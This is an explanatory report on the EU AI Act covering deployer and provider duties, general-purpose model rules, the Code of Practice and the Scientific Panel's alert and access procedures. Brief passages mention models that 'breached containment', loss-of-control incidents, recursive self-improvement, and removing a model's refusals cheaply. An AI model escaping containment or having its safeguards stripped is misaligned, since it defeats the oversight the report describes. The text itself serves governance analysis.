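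The hospital must describe how it will use the ranker, how often and for how long, who is likely to be affected, and what specific harm they might suffer. It must also explain who will oversee the tool and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It sends the results to the market surveillance authority but does not need the authority's approval. Since the 2026 amendment, it can cite or copy relevant parts of the impact assessment that data protection law may already require.

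The AI Office has drafted a questionnaire for this purpose with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, according to the European Commission's notice of 16 November 2026, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The draft is open for comment until 15 January 2027 and comes with an explanatory notice on who must do an assessment and when. The Office also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try the template on their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission also plans to offer as an online tool.

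**The right to an explanation.** Under Article 86, a rejected job applicant can ask the employer to explain the decision. *Deployer obligations*, by the Austrian regulator RTR, summarises the conditions. The deployer must have based the decision on the output of a high-risk system with a listed use other than critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must then give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

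The employer might satisfy this right by explaining that the ranker placed the applicant 80th, that recruiters looked only at the top 20, and that experience and qualifications counted most. Article 86 does not clearly entitle the applicant to know why the model gave that score, and the employer may not know either. What the employer can explain depends largely on what the provider put in the instructions. The article has formally applied since August 2026, because the amendment postponed only certain parts of the high-risk chapter. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so applicants probably cannot rely on the article before then.

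### When duties pass along the supply chain

Under Article 25, another company takes over the provider's duties in three situations:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market, as when a staffing agency sells the ranker under its own brand. The two companies may agree by contract to divide the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk. An employer that retrains the ranker on its own hiring records could fall under this rule.
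- It changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, like the employer that adapts a chatbot to rank applicants.

An employer in the second or third situation needs its own risk management, technical documentation and conformity assessment, which few employers are equipped to produce. The original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must help the new provider unless it has ruled out high-risk uses. Since the 2026 amendment, this help explicitly includes documentation, technical access, and information about known limitations and failure modes.

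For AI in regulated products, the product's manufacturer counts as the provider if the AI system is sold with the product under the manufacturer's name.

If a firm builds its ranker on someone else's language model, Article 25 requires the firm and the supplier to sign a written agreement on the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the firm needs to comply fully. The amended text names suppliers of AI models among those covered. For the ranker, the agreement might cover known biases of the model, test results in the languages of the CVs, and notice before the supplier replaces the model, though the Act does not list these items. Suppliers of free and open-source tools do not have to sign such agreements, but suppliers of general-purpose models do, even if the model is open-source.

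A small software firm has little bargaining power against a large model company, and the article does not set out what happens if the two cannot agree. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms, which the firm could at least cite in negotiations. The article's trade secret protection refers to the duties of original providers and product manufacturers, but not to the supply agreement. A supplier can probably still rely on general trade secrets law, so disputes over how much it must reveal seem likely.

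### Smaller firms and regulated products

The 2026 amendment extended several concessions for small and medium-sized enterprises to "small mid-caps". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the limits for this new category as fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Both groups can use a simplified form for the technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept, and can scale their quality management to their size. Small and medium-sized firms with no partner or linked enterprises can also meet some elements of the quality management duty in a simplified way, which only microenterprises could do until July 2026.

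These reliefs reduce paperwork, but a ranker from a five-person start-up must meet the same requirements on bias, accuracy and oversight as one from a multinational. The reliefs are also aimed at providers, so a small employer that uses the ranker has the same duties under Article 26 as a large one.

Makers of regulated products worry about having to prove similar things twice. A medical device company, for example, already has to manage risks and document its design under the device rules. The AI Act lets it combine the two sets of procedures and keep a single set of technical documentation. The Commission must publish guidelines on this by 1 August 2027. For financial institutions, complying with the governance rules in financial law also counts as complying with most of the quality management duty.

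The Commission's delegated act on overlaps with product laws, due by 2 August 2027, can go further by limiting the requirements for the system itself and most duties of providers, importers and distributors. It cannot limit deployers' duties, and it must not lower the overall level of protection. Orrick gives 2028 as the deadline, but the amendment gives 2027. Until the Commission adopts the act, a device maker cannot know which duties it can drop.

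### Systems already on the market

If the software firm launches its ranker before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly change the design afterwards, the exemption in Article 111 covers all "operators", a term that includes deployers as well as the firm. The AI Act will therefore not require an employer using the ranker to assign trained overseers or inform applicants, and a rejected applicant will probably have no right to an explanation under Article 86. Data protection and anti-discrimination law will still apply.

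The Act does not make clear how much a provider can change a system before losing the exemption. The article refers to "significant changes", while a recital describes the exemption as lasting "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged". The recital also refers to individual units of the same type and model, which suits lifts better than online software that the provider updates every few weeks. Under the article's wording, fixing a display error should not end the exemption, but replacing the underlying language model probably would, because it could change every score.

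This gives providers a reason to launch early and then avoid major improvements. Few may be able to put off such improvements for long, since models become outdated quickly and suppliers withdraw old versions. A ranker built for city administrations must comply by August 2030 even without major changes.

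## What makers of general-purpose models must do

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, and the company that trains it cannot foresee everything other firms will build with it. But the company knows how it trained the model and what the model can do, and the firms that build on it often have no other way to find out. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin says this dependence is why model makers have a "particular responsibility" under the Act.

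Chapter V of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, share information with firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report incidents and protect the model from theft.

### What counts as a general-purpose model

The Act's definition requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, but it does not specify how many. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rougher test that is easier to apply, based on training compute. This is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The Commission treats a model as general-purpose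 if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) typically takes about that much compute, so most commercial chatbots run on models well above the threshold.

The Commission calls this an "indicative criterion", as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* (2025) notes, and allows exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, however much compute its training took. The Commission first proposed a threshold ten times lower and raised it after a consultation. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the two versions. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to the law firm Freshfields.

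The guidelines also explain what counts as a single model. The Commission considers a model's life to start with the large pre-training run, the long first stage in which it learns from a huge amount of data. Every version that the same company later develops from that run is still the same model. The company can therefore update one set of documents instead of starting again with each release. But the duties also apply to all these versions, including those that are much more capable than the first.

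### Changing someone else's model

Firms often fine-tune a model they have bought or downloaded, which means training it further on their own examples. The Commission counts such a firm as a model provider only if the change is significant, because otherwise thousands of small companies would have to document models they did not create. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the firm cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model.

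Suppose the software firm that sells the tool for ranking job applicants builds it on a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The firm would become a model provider only if it used more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train the model further. Fine-tuning on a few hundred thousand CVs takes a tiny fraction of that. If the firm did exceed the threshold, it would have to document only its own changes and the new data. If the model were one with systemic risk, the firm would instead take on the full set of duties.

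This test measures the compute used to make a change, which can be a poor guide to how much the change matters. Removing a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests takes little compute, so someone who does it does not become a provider under this test. The Commission might still decide otherwise here. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* (2025) notes that the Commission gives no exhaustive method for deciding when a modification produces a new model.

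The test does not affect the rules for AI systems, so an employer that adapts a chatbot to rank job applicants still becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

### The four duties for every model

Article 53 first requires providers to draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation covers the model's architecture and size, the training method, the data sources, evaluation results, and the compute and energy used. Providers must give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request, but the public has no right to see it.

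The provider must make a second set of documents available to firms that build the model into their own systems. These documents must give the firms a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. The minimum contents include the tasks the model is meant for, its licence, its technical requirements, and the type and origin of the training data. The provider may protect its trade secrets, but disputes are likely over how much it can withhold on that ground.

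**Copyright.** The provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. That law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the owner has reserved the rights, for example through a machine-readable notice on a website. The policy must cover how the provider will find and respect these reservations. According to a recital, this duty applies wherever the model was trained. But recitals are not legally binding, and a copyright law normally covers only copying within its own territory, so a company that did all its training in California could dispute this.

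The provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train the model, using a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. The summary should name the main public datasets and, for scraped material, list the top 10% of web domains by volume of content. Smaller companies may list fewer domains. A newspaper can therefore check whether its website was one of the larger sources, but the summary does not let a novelist find out whether the company used a particular book.

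A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before it releases the model. The representative checks that the provider has prepared the documentation and met its other duties, and keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. This could give the Office an early warning, but the provider chooses the representative and presumably pays it.

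### What open-source release exempts

A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare either set of documents or appoint a representative. It must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary, because a published model does not reveal what its maker trained it on.

The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. The provider must also publish the weights (the trained parameters), the architecture and information on how to use the model. The Commission interprets these conditions as excluding licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that require companies with many users to get separate permission. It also excludes models whose providers charge for access. The provider may still require users to credit the provider.

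The exemption is based on the idea that outsiders can examine an open model themselves. They can test it freely, but downloading its weights does not show a software firm which languages had little training data. The firm may know less about an open model than about a closed one that comes with documentation.

Models with systemic risk do not get the exemption, even if they are fully open. Providers of these open models also face a practical problem with the risk duties, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

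### How a model gets into the systemic-risk class

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Articles 51 and 52, in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, set out the procedure:

1. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the Commission's line for a general-purpose model.
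2. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that the model will meet it. A company usually plans the compute for a large training run in advance, so the two weeks can start before the model exists.
3. With its notification, the provider may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It has to substantiate the argument.
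4. If the Commission is not convinced, the model stays in the class. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not suspend the duties in the meantime.
5. The Commission can also designate a model that its provider has not notified, or one below the compute line. It may do so on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel.
6. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new, objective and detailed reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before it asks again.

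The Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII to decide whether to designate a model as having systemic risk. These include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the compute used for training, test results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. They also include the number of users, and a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A model trained with relatively little compute can therefore still be designated if it is very capable or very widely used.

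The word "exceptionally" in the third step is hard to reconcile with the definition. The most advanced models keep improving, so a model trained with just over 10²⁵ FLOP may be much less capable than they are, and its provider would then have a good argument that it lacks high-impact capabilities. Such arguments should become common as more companies train models above the threshold, which raises the question of whether the threshold still identifies the right models.

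The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class and keep it up to date, but may leave out confidential business information.

### What Article 55 adds

Providers in this class have four more duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks that could arise at EU level from the model's development, release or use. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

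The article does not list the risks a provider has to look for, explain when a risk is low enough to accept, or define "undue" delay. Without harmonised standards for models, providers have to look to the Code of Practice for these details.

### The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright

Independent experts wrote the Code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters. The first two are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the third is for those whose models have systemic risk.

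The transparency chapter consists mainly of a Model Documentation Form. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the form covers details such as licensing, technical specifications, uses and datasets. It marks which entries are for the authorities and which are for firms that build on the model, so a provider can use one form to meet its duties to both. Signatories also agree to answer further questions from those firms, normally within 14 days.

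In the copyright chapter, signatories promise not to bypass paywalls when they collect data from the web, and to leave out websites known for piracy. They obey robots.txt, a file that sets out what automated programs may copy from a website. They also try to stop their models from reproducing protected works, and name a contact for complaints. These measures show only that the provider has a proper policy. According to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, they "do not affect compliance with Union law on copyright", so a company could follow the whole chapter and still lose an infringement case.

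### How signatories manage systemic risk

The safety and security chapter is much longer and has ten commitments. The experts who led its drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would need it, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Under Commitment 1, each company writes a Safety and Security Framework, a general description of how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. In the framework, the company must define risk tiers, describe the safeguards it would need at each one, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It must also describe whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on the decision to go ahead with a model. The company must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before the model goes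 on the market. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) has put a sample framework in the public domain for companies to adapt.

During development, the company runs quick, often automated tests at points chosen in advance, such as each time training compute reaches a certain level. Before release, it carries out a full assessment in which it identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

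Commitment 2 covers identification. Every signatory must assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes these four as non-negotiable. The company must also consider a wider range of harms, from major accidents to threats to fundamental rights, but it decides itself which of them are systemic risks of its model. It then develops scenarios for each risk, such as a person without scientific training using the model to make a pathogen.

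Under Commitment 3, the company analyses each risk. For the pathogen scenario, it might review the scientific literature, ask the model expert-level questions, and run a trial in which some novices plan laboratory work with the model and others without it. It then uses the results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed or the company cannot find anyone qualified. After release, the company continues the analysis by monitoring how people use the model.

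The central decision, under Commitment 4, is whether the model's risk is acceptable. The company decides this by comparing its results with its risk tiers and adding a safety margin. The tiers must rest on measurable capabilities, such as the ability to guide a novice through each step of making a known pathogen. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back. The Code sets no common limit, so two companies with the same test results could reach opposite decisions. As with high-risk systems, the provider judges its own remaining risk, but here it must also justify its criteria in writing to the AI Office.

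Commitments 5 and 6 deal with safeguards. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists examples such as filtering the training data, changing the model's behaviour and giving access in stages. The company might remove virology protocols from the data, train the model to refuse questions about them, and open those functions only to verified laboratories. The safeguards must hold up when users try to get around them. The company must also protect the weights against theft by outsiders and its own staff, unless people can already download a more capable model, since a thief would then gain little.

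Under Commitment 7, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report before release. The company uses the report to describe the model, the risk assessment and the safeguards, and to explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. If it is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 working days later. It must update the report when the reasoning in it no longer holds, and at least every six months for its most capable models. The Office does not have to approve the report, so the company can release the model as soon as it has submitted one.

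CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". That seems right about the level of detail, but the basic elements were not new. The FAR.AI talk compares the frameworks to safety policies that large developers had already adopted, and the Model Reports to the "system cards" they publish with new models. The bigger change is that a regulator now receives these documents and can question them.

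### Who is responsible inside the company

A company can ignore even its own good framework under commercial pressure if nobody in particular has to apply it. Under Commitment 8, signatories therefore divide responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. The table shows who the Code suggests for each.

| Responsibility | Task | Possible holder |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how management handles the risks | A risk or audit committee of the board |
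| Ownership | Manage the risks that one's own work creates | The head of research or of product development |
| Support and monitoring | Advise the risk owners and check on them | A chief risk officer who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Examine independently whether the whole arrangement works | The head of internal audit, with outside assessors |

Companies had questions about how to apply this commitment, and on 28 October 2026 the European Commission published a legal analysis of it, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The analysis concentrates on the division of responsibilities in Measure 8.1, where clarification is most needed. It applies the methods lawyers use for EU legislation, starting with the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, and then the purpose. It also takes account of proportionality and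 of *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should be read in a way that makes it effective. It draws on good practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for dividing responsibilities.

The method of interpretation can decide a case. Suppose a company makes its head of safety responsible for monitoring, but the head of safety reports to the head of research and depends on the research department for computing time. The company has met a literal duty to allocate the responsibility, but it has not met the duty's purpose, because the monitor depends on the person being monitored. Measure 8.2 supports the reading based on purpose, since it requires companies to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. Proportionality matters more in a start-up with 40 employees, which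 could hardly be expected to employ a separate executive for each role.

Although the Code is voluntary, it is reasonable to read it as if it were a statute. The signatories accepted a recital that calls for "purposive interpretation", and they expect the AI Office to judge them by the text, so they need to know how it will be read. The analysis does not bind the companies or the courts. It also appeared more than 15 months after the Code and almost three months after enforcement began, by which time many signatories should already have written their frameworks.

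Measure 8.3 requires a "healthy risk culture", in which staff take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk. This is the hardest part to verify from outside. A company can show that it has a whistleblowing policy and tells staff about it every year, but it would find it harder to show that an engineer who wants to delay a launch will get a fair hearing.

### Incidents and records

Commitment 9 of the Code sets fixed deadlines for reporting serious incidents "without undue delay". A company must send its first report to the AI Office within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure and within 15 days for most other serious harm. These deadlines largely match those for high-risk systems, but the Code adds a five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of the weights. The company must send further reports until it has resolved the incident. A recital states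 that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report.

Under Commitment 10, companies keep their records for at least ten years. They publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Outside researchers will therefore often see less than the AI Office does.

### Who has signed and what it changes

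On 9 September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 companies and organisations that had signed the whole Code. They include the large American developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, and France's Mistral AI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

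The European Commission listed 28 full signatories of the code of practice in April. Eight have since disappeared from the list and one has joined, but none of the eight is a major model developer. The number of signatories is also a poor guide to how many companies apply the safety chapter, because Article 56 lets providers that have no systemic-risk models limit themselves to the duties in Article 53.

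Meta is the most prominent American company missing from the list. It refused to sign in 2025, claiming that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Newswav, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*). The large Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also absent. All three must still comply with the Act for any model they place on the EU market.

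Signing the Code changes how a company proves that it complies. Under Articles 53 and 55, providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A provider that does not follow the Code must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance for the Commission to assess. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a provider compare its measures with the Code's and explain the differences. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. Signatories can expect the Commission to focus on whether they keep their commitments. The Commission also takes those commitments into account when it sets fines, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

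These advantages do not amount to legal protection. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) stresses that following the Code does not in itself fulfil the legal duty. A signatory has evidence in its favour, but not the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would give. Nor does a company automatically break the law by breaking a promise in the Code, because it may have met the article's requirements in another way.

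The 2026 amendment made the Code's limited status more explicit. It deleted the Commission's power to approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. According to a recital in the text from the Council of the EU, codes have "limited legal effect" and do not need such approval. Articles 53 and 55 still refer to an "approved" code, although the approval procedure no longer exists. The recital makes clear that providers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. For models with systemic risk, however, it cites Article 54(2), which covers representatives, where the correct reference must be Article 55(2).

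Whether a provider has signed matters more now that the AI Office can act. The Office made its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### A high-risk system built on a general-purpose model

If the software firm builds its applicant ranker on a large language model with systemic risk, both sets of rules apply. The model company must meet Articles 53 and 55, and the software firm must meet the high-risk requirements from December 2027.

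Neither company can rely on the other's compliance, because a good Model Report does not show that the ranker treats older applicants fairly, and even thorough tests of the ranker leave open whether the underlying model could be used for a cyberattack. Discrimination in hiring is not one of the four risks that every signatory has to assess, so a model company may follow the whole safety chapter without ever testing for it.

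The software firm depends on two sources for information about the model, the documentation under Article 53 and its written agreement with the model company under Article 25. The model company writes the documentation once for all its customers. It should describe the model's general limitations and the type and origin of the training data, which helps the firm manage its own risks. But Article 53 does not clearly require test results for CVs or for particular groups of people. If the firm cannot get those results through the agreement, it has to run the tests itself or choose another model.

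The two channels are poorly matched for open-source models. The provider of an open model without systemic risk does not have to write the documentation, but Article 25 still requires the agreement. Anyone can download such a model without contacting its maker, who may not know that the ranker exists and has no obvious reason to sign a contract with each user. Under a literal reading of Article 25, the software firm could break the law by using a free model whose developer does not respond to it.

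## The expert bodies and how their advice reaches a decision

When a company argues in a report to the AI Office that its new model is safe enough to release, officials have to judge whether the argument is sound. The Scientific Panel, the Advisory Forum and the AI Board advise them, but the Commission does not have to follow the advice. The three bodies differ mainly in what they can start on their own and in how the Commission has to respond.

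| | Scientific Panel | Advisory Forum | AI Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 independent experts | 174 appointed members and five permanent ones | One representative of each member state |
| Who appoints them | The Commission, after a public call | The Commission, after a public call; the Act itself names the permanent members | Each member state chooses its own |
| What it may start on its own | Qualified alerts about models, opinions and other tasks | Sub-groups on particular questions; the Act provides for opinions only on request | Opinions and recommendations on anything to do with applying the Act |
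| What the Commission must do | Decide within two weeks whether to act on a complete alert; publish opinions unless they contain confidential matter | Consult it on requests for standards and on common specifications | Consult it on requests for standards and on the high-risk guidelines; inform it before acting on an alert |

The Commission also has in-house expertise and hires outside experts. Its science service, the Joint Research Centre, runs the panel's secretariat together with the AI Office. In late 2025 the Commission hired the research organisations METR and Epoch AI and the testing company EquiStamp to help its officials judge the risk of people losing control of powerful models, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026). Contractors do the work the Commission orders and have no formal right to raise an alarm that it must answer.

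### Sixty experts

The Commission opened applications for the panel on 16 June 2025 and announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). By then the duties for model providers had applied for ten months. The delay did less harm than it might have, because the AI Office could not enforce those duties until August 2026.

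The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the rules for the panel. Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. Each EU country, along with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have at least one national on the panel and may have no more than three, as long as suitable people apply. At least four-fifths of the members, or 48 of 60, must come from these 30 countries.

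The European Commission's list of members shows 49, one more than the minimum. All 27 member states have at least one national on the panel, and seven have the maximum of three. Liechtenstein has none. The other 11 members come from countries including Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and China, and one of them is the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

These quotas depend on nationality, so they do not limit how many members work in the same place. According to the University of Cambridge, the panel's Irish chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, works at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, as do one of its Italian members and one of its Spanish members. A rule requiring EU residence would have excluded all three, and much of the relevant research takes place outside the EU.

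Candidates needed a doctorate or equivalent experience and had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas listed in the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025). The areas range from testing what models can do to measuring training compute. They include discrimination and fundamental rights, but only as risks of general-purpose models, so the panel may have few specialists in how employers hire or how banks lend.

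The panel recommends a chair and a vice-chair by majority vote, and the Commission appoints them. Members nominated Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. For individual tasks, the Commission can appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. It pays these three if the AI Office requested the task. Other members can claim travel costs, but experts are not paid for preparing a warning on their own initiative.

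National authorities can also ask for the panel's help. Suppose one of them is examining the tool that ranks job applicants and suspects that the underlying language model is causing a bias. It sends its request to the AI Office, which has two weeks to decide whether the help is necessary and proportionate, taking into account how much work the panel can handle. If the Office refuses, it must give reasons.

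The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which companies had lost control of models. Members also discussed how well people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their own successors. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members met in person for the first time on 23 November and discussed the scope of their first work on five subjects: evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and wider social risks, weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control.

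### How a qualified alert works

The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert under Article 90, which it may issue if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class.

For example, a company might publish the weights of a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. A panel member who works on biosecurity might then download the model and find that it can guide a novice through several steps of making a dangerous pathogen. The model might satisfy both conditions for an alert.

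The member does not need the Commission's permission to start preparing one. If at least three members want to hear from outsiders first, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise a hearing. But the secretariat must publish the conclusions and the participants' names, so a hearing is poorly suited to discussing sensitive details, such as those of a pathogen.

The alert must identify a contact point for the provider, describe the facts and explain the panel's reasons. At least 31 of the 60 members must then vote for it, because the European Commission requires a majority of all members. An absence therefore makes the alert harder to adopt. The panel may ease this requirement through its rules of procedure, which can include a "silence procedure" where members who do not object by a deadline normally count as agreeing.

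The panel sends the alert to the AI Office through a secure interface. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its enforcement powers. The deadline covers only this decision, so an evaluation of the model can take much longer. The Office can also ask the panel for more information, and it does not count the alert as complete until the answer arrives. The regulation does not limit how often the Office may ask.

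The AI Office must inform the Board before acting. The secretariat then consults the chair and appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on the measures. In the pathogen example, the Commission could also designate the model as having systemic risk, and Article 55 would then apply to the company.

If the Office decides not to act, it closes the alert, and the regulation does not require it to tell the panel why. This omission is strange, because the Office must give reasons when it refuses a request for documents, which needs far fewer votes than an alert. The panel could respond by adopting an opinion on the same model. The secretariat would have to publish the opinion, except where this would disclose trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests.

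The Commission's accounts of the panel's meetings up to late November 2026 mention no qualified alert and no formal opinion, which is unsurprising for a body still deciding on its first projects. They are weak evidence that the panel sent no alert, because the duty to publish covers opinions and recommendations but does not mention alerts. The panel could have sent one, and the Office could have closed it, without any public record.

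### Who controls what the experts can see

The biosecurity expert could test the model independently because anyone could download it. For a closed model, the most important evidence may be in the company's internal test results, which the panel cannot demand directly.

A rapporteur who needs documents from a company must first get the approval of a third of the members (20 of 60). The request then goes to the AI Office. The rapporteur has to show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request covers no more than the task requires. The Office decides within two weeks whether the request is necessary and proportionate, weighing it against the company's interest in keeping trade secrets. If it agrees, it may prepare a formal request for the Commission to send to the company.

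| | Qualified alert | Request for company information |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | 31 of 60 | 20 of 60 |
| Who can start it | Any members | Only a rapporteur appointed for a task |
| Time for the AI Office to decide | Two weeks from a complete alert | Two weeks from a complete request |
| If the AI Office declines | It closes the alert | It must give the panel its reasons and report to the Board |

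One objection to these rules, which their text supports, is that they leave the AI Office in control of the evidence that experts might use to question the Office's judgement. Members can begin work on an alert whenever they like, but only a rapporteur appointed by the Commission can ask for documents. The Office then judges whether the request is necessary. Even after the documents arrive, it can withhold them if it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality.

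The access rules also fit badly with the voting rules. Only the rapporteur and the two contributors may read the documents, and only for a limited time. If the documents reveal a serious danger, at least 28 of the 31 votes needed for an alert must come from members who have not seen them. Those members would have to trust their three colleagues or vote on other available evidence.

There are good reasons for some of this. Internal reports on a frontier model can contain trade secrets and instructions for getting around its safeguards, and sharing them with 60 people in many countries would make a leak much more likely. A formal request also creates a legal obligation for the company, and the Commission may have to defend the request in court, so it is reasonable for the Commission to check it before signing.

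The AI Office must also report regularly to the Board on the requests it has received and how it decided them, so national governments would learn of any pattern of refusals. The Commission may also appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf, which gives some experts another way to take part.

Early practice suggests that the Office is willing to cooperate with the panel. After the special meeting in October, the panel contributed questions to the Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which their models had breached containment. But the Office also wanted those answers, and helping to write a question does not give a panel member the right to read the reply. The Office's willingness to cooperate will be tested more when the panel suspects a problem that the Office does not want to pursue.

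Confidentiality justifies a check on the panel's requests, but it does not explain why the AI Office should make the final decision. The Board learns about refusals only through the Office's reports, and the regulation gives the Board no power to reverse a refusal. A right to have the Board review refusals would keep the documents just as secure.

### Whether the experts are independent enough

Article 68, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, forbids panel members to take instructions from anyone. During their term, they also may not work for or have a contract with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models if this could affect their independence. The call for candidates applied the ban on such jobs and contracts from the day of application and left out the condition about independence. Read literally, the call would have excluded anyone with a paid chatbot subscription,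 so the regulation's wording makes more sense.

The rule applies to the experts personally. If an AI company pays a research organisation to test its models, the organisation's staff have no contract with the company, so one of them could join the panel and advise on a model made by their employer's client. People who know how to test advanced models often learned by working with the companies that build them. METR, which the Commission has hired, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, according to The Irish Times.

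This does not mean that any current member has such a conflict. According to the European Commission, most members work in universities, and the others work in organisations linked to the public sector, in independent research or in civil society. The Commission publishes the members' declarations of interests and biographies, and whether a member has a conflict has to be judged case by case from those documents.

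The declaration form covers the past five years. Candidates must list their jobs, consultancies and unpaid posts with organisations that have an interest in the panel's field, and current investments above a certain value. They must also declare any research support, financial or otherwise, that they or their research organisation received. Free access to a model would probably count. A fee that an AI company paid the organisation for testing fits this category less well, because it is a payment for a service. But the regulation's general duty covers any interest that people could reasonably see as compromising, so a careful expert would declare the fee anyway.

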